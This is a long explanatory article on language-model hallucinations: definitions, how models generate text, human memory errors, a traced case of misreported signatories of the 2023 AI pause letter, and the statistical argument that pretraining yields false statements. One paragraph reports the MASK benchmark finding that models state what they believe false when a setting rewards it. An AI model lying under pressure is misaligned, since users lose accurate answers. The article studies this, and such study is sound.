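# Confident false claims by language models, and how far models and readers can be trusted to recall details from long texts

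## What a hallucination is, and what it means for a model or a person to recall a text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Much of what they produce is correct, but they also produce false statements in the same fluent, confident wording, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines them as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and it gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three wrong dates.

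People make mistakes that look similar. Someone who read a long article last month will usually remember what it argued, but may also feel sure that it mentioned someone it didn't. Models and people are both prone to such mistakes when asked who signed "Pause Giant AI Experiments", the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The list of signatories is public, so the question has a definite answer, but wrong answers are common.

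### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers agree less on the definition than OpenAI's short version suggests. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in their titles, and found that only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the first authors, of whom 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, though only four had done so in their own work. The distinction matters because "I am not sure, but perhaps 1952" gives the reader a warning that a bare "1952" lacks. Abstention, in which the model declines to answer or replies "I don't know", is not hallucination, but it is less common than one would like. For example, when Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy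 incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, each gave a different wrong answer.

A hallucination differs from a lie, which *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines as stating what one believes to be false, with the intent that the listener accept it. As a stand-in for a model's belief, the paper uses the answer the model gives when asked neutrally, provided that it stays consistent over several askings. It then compares this with the model's answer to the same question in a setting that rewards a false answer. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more accurate "beliefs" (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). So inaccuracy and dishonesty do not decrease together, and a reader cannot tell from a false sentence alone which of them produced it.

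Papers disagree about whether outdated answers are hallucinations. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) imagine a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. They don't call this a hallucination because the answer, though false, is consistent with the model's training text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) does count such answers. The narrower definition seems more useful, since newer training text or a web search fixes an outdated answer without anyone having to explain why the model made something up.

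A model can also faithfully copy an error from a bad source. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts that in February 2025 Google's AI Overview, which places a generated summary above search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts false statements by tracing them back to the training text. In some cases the training text contained the correct fact and the model still got it wrong, as often happened with the colleges that US senators attended. In others it contained the wrong fact, as was true of many non-existent software packages that models recommended. Sometimes it contained neither. Ravichander and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, while Bang and colleagues exempt any statement that some part of the training text supports. Applying either definition requires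 access to the training text, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models. Without it, they can show that an answer is wrong, but usually not whether the error began with the model or its source.

### False to the text, or false to the world

The oldest way to classify hallucinations is by what they contradict. Early work dealt with machine translation and summarising, where output was checked against the source document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary saying the regulator rejected it. Researchers call this a faithfulness error, or an intrinsic hallucination. When there is no source document, output is checked against facts about the world, and a false claim is called a factuality error. *A Unified Definition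 of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse.

A statement can be true of the world but false according to a source document, or the reverse. Bang and colleagues describe a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars. A model asked where the Games took place according to the document answers "Paris", which is true of the world but contradicts the document. Liu and colleagues conclude that people can label a statement a hallucination only after specifying which source determines the truth and which takes precedence when sources conflict. They point out that a claim to have cut hallucinations by 40% means little unless the people making it specify both. The meaning of "extrinsic" also varies. It first described a statement that the source document could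 neither confirm nor refute, but Bang and colleagues use it for a statement inconsistent with the training text.

Hallucinations can also be divided by whether the thing described exists. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes factual contradiction, an error about something real, from factual fabrication, and reports that contradiction is more common. Murakami and the Nobel Prize both exist, so that error is a contradiction. A warm description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that Bang and colleagues deliberately made up, is a fabrication. Ravichander and colleagues caught invented software packages automatically by looking each one up in the public index of Python packages. Checking whether something exists would not catch a real scientist wrongly added to a real letter, because finding that error requires the list of signatories.

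A single sentence can also mix true and false claims. In a made-up example from Liu and colleagues, a summary says that a company "exceeded analyst expectations" with quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion. The revenue figure is right, but the company missed expectations. Researchers therefore break multi-paragraph answers into atomic claims, which are single checkable statements such as "X signed the letter", and judge each one separately.

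### How a model produces an answer

A training program first runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, so that it gives a high probability to whatever comes next in the text. The text has no labels marking statements as true or false, and statistical theory shows that the model would make some errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

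Roughly speaking, software begins answering a question by splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converting each into a row of numbers. The model passes these through many layers of calculation, in which a mechanism called attention determines how much each token affects the calculations for the others. The result is a probability, for every token in the model's vocabulary, that it comes next. The software picks one, usually from among the most likely, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end.

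Suppose the text so far reads "Among those who signed the letter was". The next token has to begin a name, and the probabilities may be spread thinly over a dozen names that would fit, but the software still picks one. The finished sentence shows only that name, so it can look the same whether the name was almost certain or about as probable as several others.

The model doesn't consult a list of signatories at any point in this loop. Whatever it retains about the letter is spread across the same parameters that produce its grammar. This mechanism doesn't justify the inference in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American opinion article, that there is little reason to think the outputs connect to any internal representation at all. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies a model acquires in training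 as largely opaque even to its developers, but the company's researchers have since found some of them. According to VentureBeat, they identified a circuit that stops the model from answering by default, and other internal features that switch this circuit off when the question concerns something the model knows. A hallucination can result when the subject is familiar but the particular fact is missing. So something inside the model does affect whether it answers, but in these cases it responds to familiarity with the subject, which is a poor guide to whether the sentence will be true.

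When a model has a search tool, the system sends out a query and adds the results to the model's input. The model still generates its answer token by token, as it does without search. The joke about the bees got through in a system of this kind.

### Recall from training and reading from context

For almost all evidence about hallucination, it matters whether the model was recalling from training or reading from context. In recall from training, a model answers from what its parameters retain, with no document to read. In reading from context, it answers from text that a user or search tool has supplied, or that it wrote earlier in the session.

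A model can fail to recall a fact because the fact was absent from the training text or appeared too rarely for the model to learn it reliably. Recall can also fail when the fact is retrievable but the question's wording does not elicit it. Kim and colleagues separate these cases by rewording the question without adding hints. If any rewording gets the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a puzzle in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no rewording works, they infer that the fact is missing or that the model cannot retrieve it. About ten paraphrases give a fairly stable result. Existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on errors that persisted through every rewording, which were the hardest to fix even with outside information.

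When a model answers from a text in its context, the fact it needs is in that text, and errors come from how the model uses it. The model may garble or overlook a passage, or associations from training may override the text. In an example constructed by Liu and colleagues, a retrieved document states that Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, has no real capital, but the model answers that the capital is Freedstadt. Anyone with the document can quickly check such an answer. When a model recalls a fact from training instead, there may be no such document to check, because, as Bang and colleagues note, the relevant fact could be anywhere in the training data.

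Long answers blur the boundary between recalling and reading, because each token the model produces becomes part of the context for the next one. If the model recalls a name wrongly in the second paragraph, it can read that name back from the context when it produces the ninth. The ninth paragraph may then be false even though it is faithful to the second.

### What people keep of a text

Psychologists make a similar distinction in human memory between verbatim memory, which holds the exact words, names and numbers of a text, and gist memory, which holds its meaning. Verbatim memory generally fades sooner, so a reader keeps the argument but few of the details, and tends to fill gaps with whatever fits. Source confusion is a different error, in which a reader attaches a genuine detail to the wrong source. For example, a reader may correctly remember that a well-known scientist signed a warning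 about AI in 2023, but think it was the pause letter when it was the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence about extinction that the Center for AI Safety, another US non-profit, published that May. A model's errors resemble these in behaviour. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds the resemblance in gap-filling and the pull towards a coherent account, and stresses that models have no memory of lived episodes. A model may also be completing a list that its training text never contained, whereas a reader who misremembers a list has often seen it.

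### The dispute over the word

Each of the rival names for these errors implies a cause. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception with no external stimulus, so the word suggests faulty senses, but a language model has no senses. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient reconstructs from knowledge and expectation without meaning to deceive. That word suggests filling a gap in memory with something plausible. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term is kinder to people with mental illness and doesn't suggest malice. Not all practitioners share these concerns. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers favoured "fabrication".

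Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who applied it to people who don't care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who care enough to hide the truth. They argue that chatbots produce at least "soft" bullshit, text generated without concern for truth and without any intent to mislead people about that lack of concern. In the Scientific American article, they add the moral argument that language that treats a program as an agent shifts blame away from its makers and users. On their account, though, a chatbot is bullshitting even when its answer is correct, so the word can't be used to count errors.

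Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three because chatbots have no perceptual experience to go wrong and no personal past to misremember, and because specialists on the human mind do not agree on what hallucination or confabulation is. Technical authors also use "confabulation" in ways that nearly contradict each other. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for arbitrary wrong answers, meaning ones that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Their example is a model that names the target of a cancer drug correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rewording or change of settings corrects, and would call the drug example a semantic illusion. Yarin Gal is an author of both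 papers. "Hallucination" is a poor metaphor, but most people in the field recognise it, and it can serve as a label for false output without implying a cause.

### Why a list of names is a hard test

Kalai and colleagues contrast spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, with birthdays, which follow none. Models also rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because training text repeats them so often. Whether a particular person signed an open letter is mostly like a birthday. Someone could understand what the pause letter asked for, and know the views of every prominent AI researcher, and still be unable to work out who signed it. The most famous signatories recur in news reports, but most of the names appear in few places, and hardly anyone writes down that a given person did not sign.

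People who had already voiced alarm about AI were more likely to sign the letter, so its gist suggests a set of plausible names, some of which are not on it. A model completing the sentence and a reader trying to remember it both tend to choose from that set. A wrong name is then harder to notice, because it still belongs to a real person with a fitting job and opinions, and the rest of the sentence reads the same as it would with a correct name.

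## A traced case: who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

Errors about the pause letter are easier to trace than most, because the Future of Life Institute published its list of signatories and journalists reported on changes to it. We can also be fairly sure which of the best-known people signed. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training* reproduces the top of the list as it stood in 2023. The first names are Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; Elon Musk; the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

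Other sources confirm that several of them signed. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) announced Bengio's signature. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with experts including Bengio and Russell, while the other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. Musk told a Paris conference in June 2023 that he had never expected anyone to agree to a pause but wanted to call for one "for the record" (Fortune, 2023).

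People have still managed to get the list wrong in several ways, and some of the errors began on the institute's own page.

### False names at launch

The institute gave journalists the letter early, under embargo, so that they could prepare articles to publish when the embargo lifted. Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* reported that, before then, the names at the top of the list included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Altman's name was especially surprising because he appeared to be calling on his own company to stop training its next model. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reported that people had also impersonated Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China, whose entry misspelled "People's Republic".

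Adding a fake signature took little skill because the institute had no proper system for verifying signatures when the letter first went online. Anthony Aguirre, a vice-president of the institute, told Gorrell that the Altman and Gates signatures were fake, and that staff had removed them and tightened the vetting as soon as they found out. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo lifted. The rapper Ja Rule also seemed to be among the signatories at the top of the list. In response, the institute stopped displaying new signatures until its vetting caught up, though it kept collecting them.

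In an FAQ dated 31 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute blamed an early leak for the false signatures. It said people had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and some names were "incorrectly and maliciously added" before the letter was ready to be published widely. The leak probably explains the first forgeries, but it can't explain why Altman's name came back after the embargo had ended.

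It is less clear how much the institute had verified by then. According to Vice, the institute said it had confirmed all signatories through direct communication. But in the notice on the letter it promised this only for signatures "near the top of the list", and in its published answers it also vouched only for the top. The narrower claim is easier to believe, because the institute had more than a thousand names to check within days. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that they didn't trust any of the list. Their distrust went too far, because a Reuters reporter had confirmed the signatures of Musk and of Emad Mostaque, head of the image-generation company Stability AI. But a name further down the list was weak evidence that the person had signed.

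The Future of Life Institute has since described a fuller procedure for one of its open letters. Every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review. The institute marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration that they signed. The page for the pause letter gives an address for anyone who believes their name is there by mistake.

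Removing a false name from the original page doesn't remove it from copies. A journalist who accurately copied the list while it falsely included Altman would have published a false claim, and a language model trained on that article could repeat it. Bang and colleagues' definition would not count the model's answer as a hallucination, but the answer would still mislead readers.

### Errors that appeared in retellings

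Yann LeCun's name was removed from the letter, and he publicly denied in March 2023 that he had signed it. Yet in early May, about five weeks after the letter came out, Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* stated that LeCun "also signed the letter and has concerns about the technology". The article went on to quote him predicting a new renaissance for humanity and rejecting the idea that machines would dominate people, which should have raised doubts that he had signed.

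There are at least three ways this could have happened. The writer may have relied on a copy of the list, or an early news report, that included the forged entry. The writer may have confused LeCun with Bengio, who did sign the letter and who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, the subject of the article. Or the writer may have confused the letter with the Asilomar Principles, an earlier set of guidelines for AI that the letter cites. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, LeCun was among those who agreed to the principles. Nothing in the article favours one of these explanations over the others.

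The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body, made a different mistake. Its post about the letter named the right people but described two of them as "DeepMind researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell". Neither worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The list correctly placed Bengio at Mila and the University of Montreal, and Russell at Berkeley. Some DeepMind employees did sign, as Vice reported. Someone probably shortened a sentence that mentioned DeepMind researchers separately from Bengio and Russell, perhaps losing the comma or "and" between them.

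Both errors were still uncorrected in 2026. A copy of the Smithsonian article from June included the sentence about LeCun, and a copy of the IET post from April placed Bengio and Russell at DeepMind. Most readers have no reason to doubt either statement, so it isn't surprising if nobody asked for a correction.

### Geoffrey Hinton and the overlapping lists

An online reference database lists Geoffrey Hinton as a signatory of the pause letter, but he did not sign it. The claim seems plausible because Hinton helped develop the neural networks that modern AI depends on, and in May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He explained his decision not to sign by telling CNN that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't" (Korn, *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’*). The same week, he told Reuters that a pause was "utterly unrealistic"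 (Fortune, 2023).

Prakash (2023) also reported that Hinton hadn't signed, in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, published the day the news broke. The Smithsonian article that was wrong about LeCun got this right too, and gave Hinton's reason. A reader who checked its claim about Hinton and found it accurate might well have trusted the one about LeCun a few lines earlier.

Only weeks later, Hinton did sign a similar document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. His name comes first, and many of the other names are familiar too.

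| Person | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque | Signed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Did not sign | Signed |
| Sam Altman | Forged entry, removed | Signed |
| Bill Gates | Forged entry, removed | Signed |

So someone who remembers seeing Altman's name on a 2023 warning about AI may be remembering his genuine signature on the extinction statement in May, the forged one on the pause letter in March, or both. When the extinction statement appeared, Fortune (2023) noted that its signatories included many leading figures who had "sat out" the pause letter. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

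Someone could reasonably sign one and not the other. The Center for AI Safety explains in its newsletter that it meant the extinction statement to establish a consensus about risk, whereas the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable. Hinton could accept that AI might cause human extinction and still believe that a six-month pause wouldn't happen. Readers who remember only the gist of the two documents forget this difference.

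A third document makes confusion more likely. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform humanity at most intellectual tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI would be safe, and strong public support for building it. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (Nolan, 2025) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Wozniak among the signatories. The Decoder called the organisers the "AI pause group" in its headline. The sentence "Hinton signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a halt to AI development" is therefore roughly true of the October 2025 statement but false of the March 2023 letter.

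The overlap probably explains the database's error. If a person made the error, it would be an example of source confusion. A language model could make the same error because its training text often mentions Hinton alongside Bengio, Russell and open letters about AI. Both explanations are inferences from the similarity of the lists. The error could also have come from an earlier article.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes several similar letters from July 2026 alone. Microsoft organised one defending AI models that anyone can download, and 235 companies signed it. OpenAI was not among the original signatories but joined later, so an accurate list of names copied on the first day would have become incomplete.

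### A check that never reached the names

An automated check is meant to compare the database's entries with their sources. For the entry on the pause letter, it returned "confirmed", with 95% confidence. The accompanying note covered the letter's title, date, publisher and web address, but did not mention any signatories. The verdict still seemed to apply to the whole entry, so the false claim about Hinton passed the check.

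The layout of the organiser's page suggests how this could happen. The main text of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains the title, the date and the full letter, but visitors have to open a separate list to see everyone who signed. A program that fetched only the main text would find everything in the note and none of the names. We don't know whether the database's check worked this way. It may have had the names but not checked them.

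The 95% isn't much help unless the reader knows what it covers. It was reasonable as confidence in the title, date, publisher and address, but wrong as confidence in the whole entry, because nothing in the note supported that. Someone looking at the database would naturally assume it covered the whole entry. A check that reported a result for each atomic claim would have shown that "Hinton signed the letter" was unchecked. We can't judge from this one failure how well automated checkers perform in general.

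Credibility ratings have a similar limitation. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a reference page about the letter, gives it three out of five for credibility. According to the page, this rating is based on the publisher. It may help someone decide how seriously to take the institute's arguments, but it doesn't show whether a particular person signed.

It is also unclear whether a person or a chatbot made the Hinton error. Chatbots are known for this sort of mistake, but a researcher could have made it too. There seems to be no published example of a chatbot misstating who signed this letter, with the question and answer preserved. Without one, the case is evidence about how false claims survive in written sources, but it can't be used to compare the reliability of people and models.

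It also can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. The Smithsonian article, the IET post and the database entry are included here because each contains a mistake. Fortune and CNN reported correctly that Hinton had not signed, and many other publications presumably got the list right without anyone remarking on it. To measure an error rate, someone would have to collect retellings without knowing which were wrong, then check every name.

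### Counts that were right on different days

The number of signatures is hard to state for a different reason, which is that it kept changing. Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause* reported more than 500. On 29 March 2023 Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100, and the IET's post gave over 1,300. By Friday 31 March the total had passed 1,800, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In September The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000. All of these figures could have been accurate when the journalists reported them, even though they seem to contradict each other.

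Vice reported more than 30,000 signatures in an article about the letter's first days, when other outlets were counting between 1,100 and 1,800. Vice may have included signatures that the institute had collected but not yet displayed, or an editor may have updated the number later. The institute's answers to common questions, dated the same Friday as the Reuters report, mention over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors. That is at least 3,300 people if few were both, far more than Reuters counted. The institute described its answers as a live document, so it could have revised the numbers after that date. The totals on display may also have lagged well behind the signatures received.

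Some articles gave signature counts that were already out of date. The Smithsonian article gave "about 1,400" in May, well below the total that Reuters had reported in March. In July, Fortune (2023) wrote that 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers had signed "back in March". This was a fair description of the first day or so, but anyone who took it as the final total would have been wrong by a factor of nearly thirty.

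The count has also gone down, from 33,705 signatures in Longterm Wiki's stored copy of the institute's page, dated 23 February 2026, to 31,810 on a later version of the page. The institute may have removed duplicates or false entries, but it gives no reason for the drop. A higher figure is therefore not necessarily more recent. The figure in Longterm Wiki's summary, "over 33,000", was right in February but later became too high.

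The 2025 superintelligence statement could also be confused with the pause letter. It had 32,214 signatories when TheZvi wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a number between the two totals for the pause letter. Someone who remembered only "about 32,000 signatures on a letter from the Future of Life Institute" could not tell which document it was. The statement's total has since risen to 134,015.

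### Four types of error

The mistakes in this case fall into four types, and finding each one requires different evidence.

Altman's forged signature was **false at source**. Comparing a news report with the institute's list would not have exposed it, since the two agreed. Exposing it required asking Altman or the institute, or finding a public statement from him. This is the only type of false claim for which checking the original document can make a reader more confident that the claim is true.

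The claim that Hinton signed the pause letter is false, but he has signed other letters about AI, so a search for his name along with "open letter" will turn up plenty of apparent support. The obvious place to check is the pause letter's own list of signatories, though proving that a name is missing from more than 30,000 entries is harder than finding one that is there. A search can miss a name because of a different spelling or a page that hasn't finished loading. Hinton's own statement to CNN is better evidence than any search.

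Calling Bengio and Russell DeepMind researchers is a **wrong attribute**. A checker who asked only whether both men had signed would have accepted the sentence. The job description is easy to skip because it looks like background information. Breaking the sentence into atomic claims would separate "Bengio signed the letter" from "Bengio worked at DeepMind", and the checker could test both against the institute's list, which gives each person's position beside their name.

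An **outdated number** was once correct, so a checker who finds a different total on the institute's page today can't conclude that the writer made a mistake without knowing which date the writer meant. Adding "as of 31 March 2023" to the figure of 1,800 would have kept it accurate.

LeCun's supposed signature is harder to classify. If the Smithsonian writer relied on the forged entry, the error was false at source and the magazine repeated it. If the writer was thinking of the Asilomar Principles, the sentence put the right person on the wrong list. If the writer confused LeCun with Bengio, the error doesn't fit any of the four types. LeCun's denial shows that the sentence is false, but finding out which of these happened would require the writer's notes.

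## Why training on true text still produces false statements: the statistical argument

Some of the errors about the pause letter began at the source, as Altman's forged signature did. But Kalai and colleagues argue that even a model trained only on true text would write some false statements. Their paper, published as a preprint in September 2025 and in Nature in April 2026, contains a theorem about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also makes an argument, closer to economics than to mathematics, about the tests developers use afterwards.

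The theorem extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which considers posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But if a program makes up a whole post that names a person, a café and a day, the post will almost certainly be false, however typical it sounds.

### From writing statements to judging them

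The proof compares writing with the easier task of labeling a given statement valid (true) or invalid (false). Each statement to be labeled has a 50% chance of being true, in which case it is drawn from the same distribution as the training text. Otherwise it is a plausible false statement, with every such statement equally likely to be picked.

Any language model can play, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. A model that wrote only true statements, in roughly the proportions of the training text, would do well at this quiz. So if the facts are such that a model must do badly at the quiz, it must also write some false statements. The exact relation is:

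err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz questions the rule gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements, and |E| the number of plausible false ones.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration, explained below.

The bound has a factor of two because the model writes any false statement the rule accepts at least twice as often as that statement appears in the quiz. The rule accepts a statement only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), since false statements share half the questions equally.

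The rule also rejects any true statement whose probability is at or below the threshold. A calibrated model gives the statements at or below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Each true statement among them has probability at most 1/|E|, so the true statements account for at most |V|/|E| of the total, and false statements account for the rest.

The bound can be close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 500 of their birthdays and guesses evenly among 365 dates for the rest. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The model gives each statement about the people whose birthdays it hasn't learned a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule rejects all of these statements, including the true ones. The rule therefore misclassifies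 half of the true statements and none of the false ones, and err_iiv is 25%. Here δ is zero, so the bound is 50% minus about 0.3%, or 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is 49.9%, because one guess in 365 is right.

### What the calibration term does

Consider the group of statements whose probability under the model is above the threshold. δ is the difference between how often the model produces a statement from this group and how often the training distribution does. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 30% of the days given a "30% chance of rain". Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every statement the same probability has a δ of zero.

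Without this term the bound would be false, since a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, works through this case. That model rejects nearly every true statement in the quiz, so 2·err_iiv is close to 1. But it writes "I don't know" every time, while the training text contains the phrase only occasionally, so δ is also close to 1 and the bound falls to about zero. A model that only recites sentences from its training text also avoids errors. A fresh sample from the same distribution would include some true statements that are missing from the training text, which the model never writes, and its δ is their share of the sample.

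Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the training text. If a model writes statements above the threshold too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same small factor lowers the loss. OpenAI's preprint shows that the loss initially changes at a rate of exactly δ under this rescaling. A model with a large δ can therefore still be improved easily, and training will usually make that improvement.

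This argument mainly concerns base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining, whereas people use chatbots that have had further training. The inequality holds for any model, but it is informative only when δ is small, and further training can increase δ by making calibration worse. On a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the model to earn higher scores. So the theorem explains why pretraining produces false statements, but it doesn't set a minimum error rate for ChatGPT or Claude.

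Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training text. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that the training text gives no evidence that one unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, a model that writes anything new will very probably write falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training text alone does not fix this. The second assumption is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule and apply it to sums it has never seen.

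### Facts that appear once

The bound is useful only if err_iiv can be roughly estimated. Alan Turing devised a method that helps do this for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose someone has collected 1,000 birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once in the collection. Turing's method estimates that about 20% of further notices will be about people who are not in the collection.

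Kalai and colleagues call the equivalent fraction in training text the singleton rate, sr. Their proof relies on the fact that nothing in the training text reveals an answer that it doesn't contain. One can therefore pretend that someone chooses the true birthday of each missing person only after training has ended, and no training method can beat chance at guessing it. With at least 99% probability,

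err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. Ignoring the smaller terms, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. How safely one can ignore them depends on N. With a billion examples and δ at zero, the guarantee is about 19%. With a million it is only about 8%.

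The estimate can't be raised by much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. This model memorises every answer in its training data and guesses at random on all other questions.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem either, because a calibrated model learns how often writers admit ignorance, and their gaps in knowledge differ from its own. The theorem holds even when "I don't know" counts as a valid response and the text contains many examples of it.

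Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film facts at a time, and varied the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. One reason it stayed below 100% is that miscalibration, which the bound subtracts, also rose.

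They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, the type of network behind modern chatbots, on invented biographies, and deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating some of the training examples. In one model, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40% and left accuracy on direct questions roughly unchanged. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. These results are decent support for the theory's direction, though the models are tiny by current standards and the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the reviewers.

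### A signatory whom the training text names once

Suppose that the training text mentions a little-known engineer's signature on the pause letter exactly once. The model may have memorised that mention, as the calibrated model in the proof does, and so answer correctly about her. The theorem guarantees errors only on facts missing from the training text, and it uses singletons only to estimate how common those facts are. If most signatories who appear in the text appear once, a large share of the questions that people might ask probably concern signatories who don't appear at all. A real model may also fail to memorise a single mention, which would add errors beyond the guaranteed minimum.

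The singleton result doesn't explain the false claim that Geoffrey Hinton signed. Several news outlets reported that he hadn't, so any training text that included their articles would contain the fact more than once. Kalai and Vempala discuss a similar exception. The titles of books and papers usually appear in many places, such as CVs and publication indexes, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references, but models became notorious for doing so.

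Kalai and colleagues suggest that such errors come from models that represent the facts badly. Their example is an older type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", "She" is too far back to affect whether the model predicts "her mind" or "his mind". If "He" and "She" are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A modern model that wrongly added Hinton to the list would have a subtler fault. The theory allows for such errors but can't predict how common they are.

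### Open questions and yes/no questions

How often an ignorant model is wrong depends on how many wrong answers are available. For questions with one right answer among C choices, and no option to abstain, the paper proves that

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

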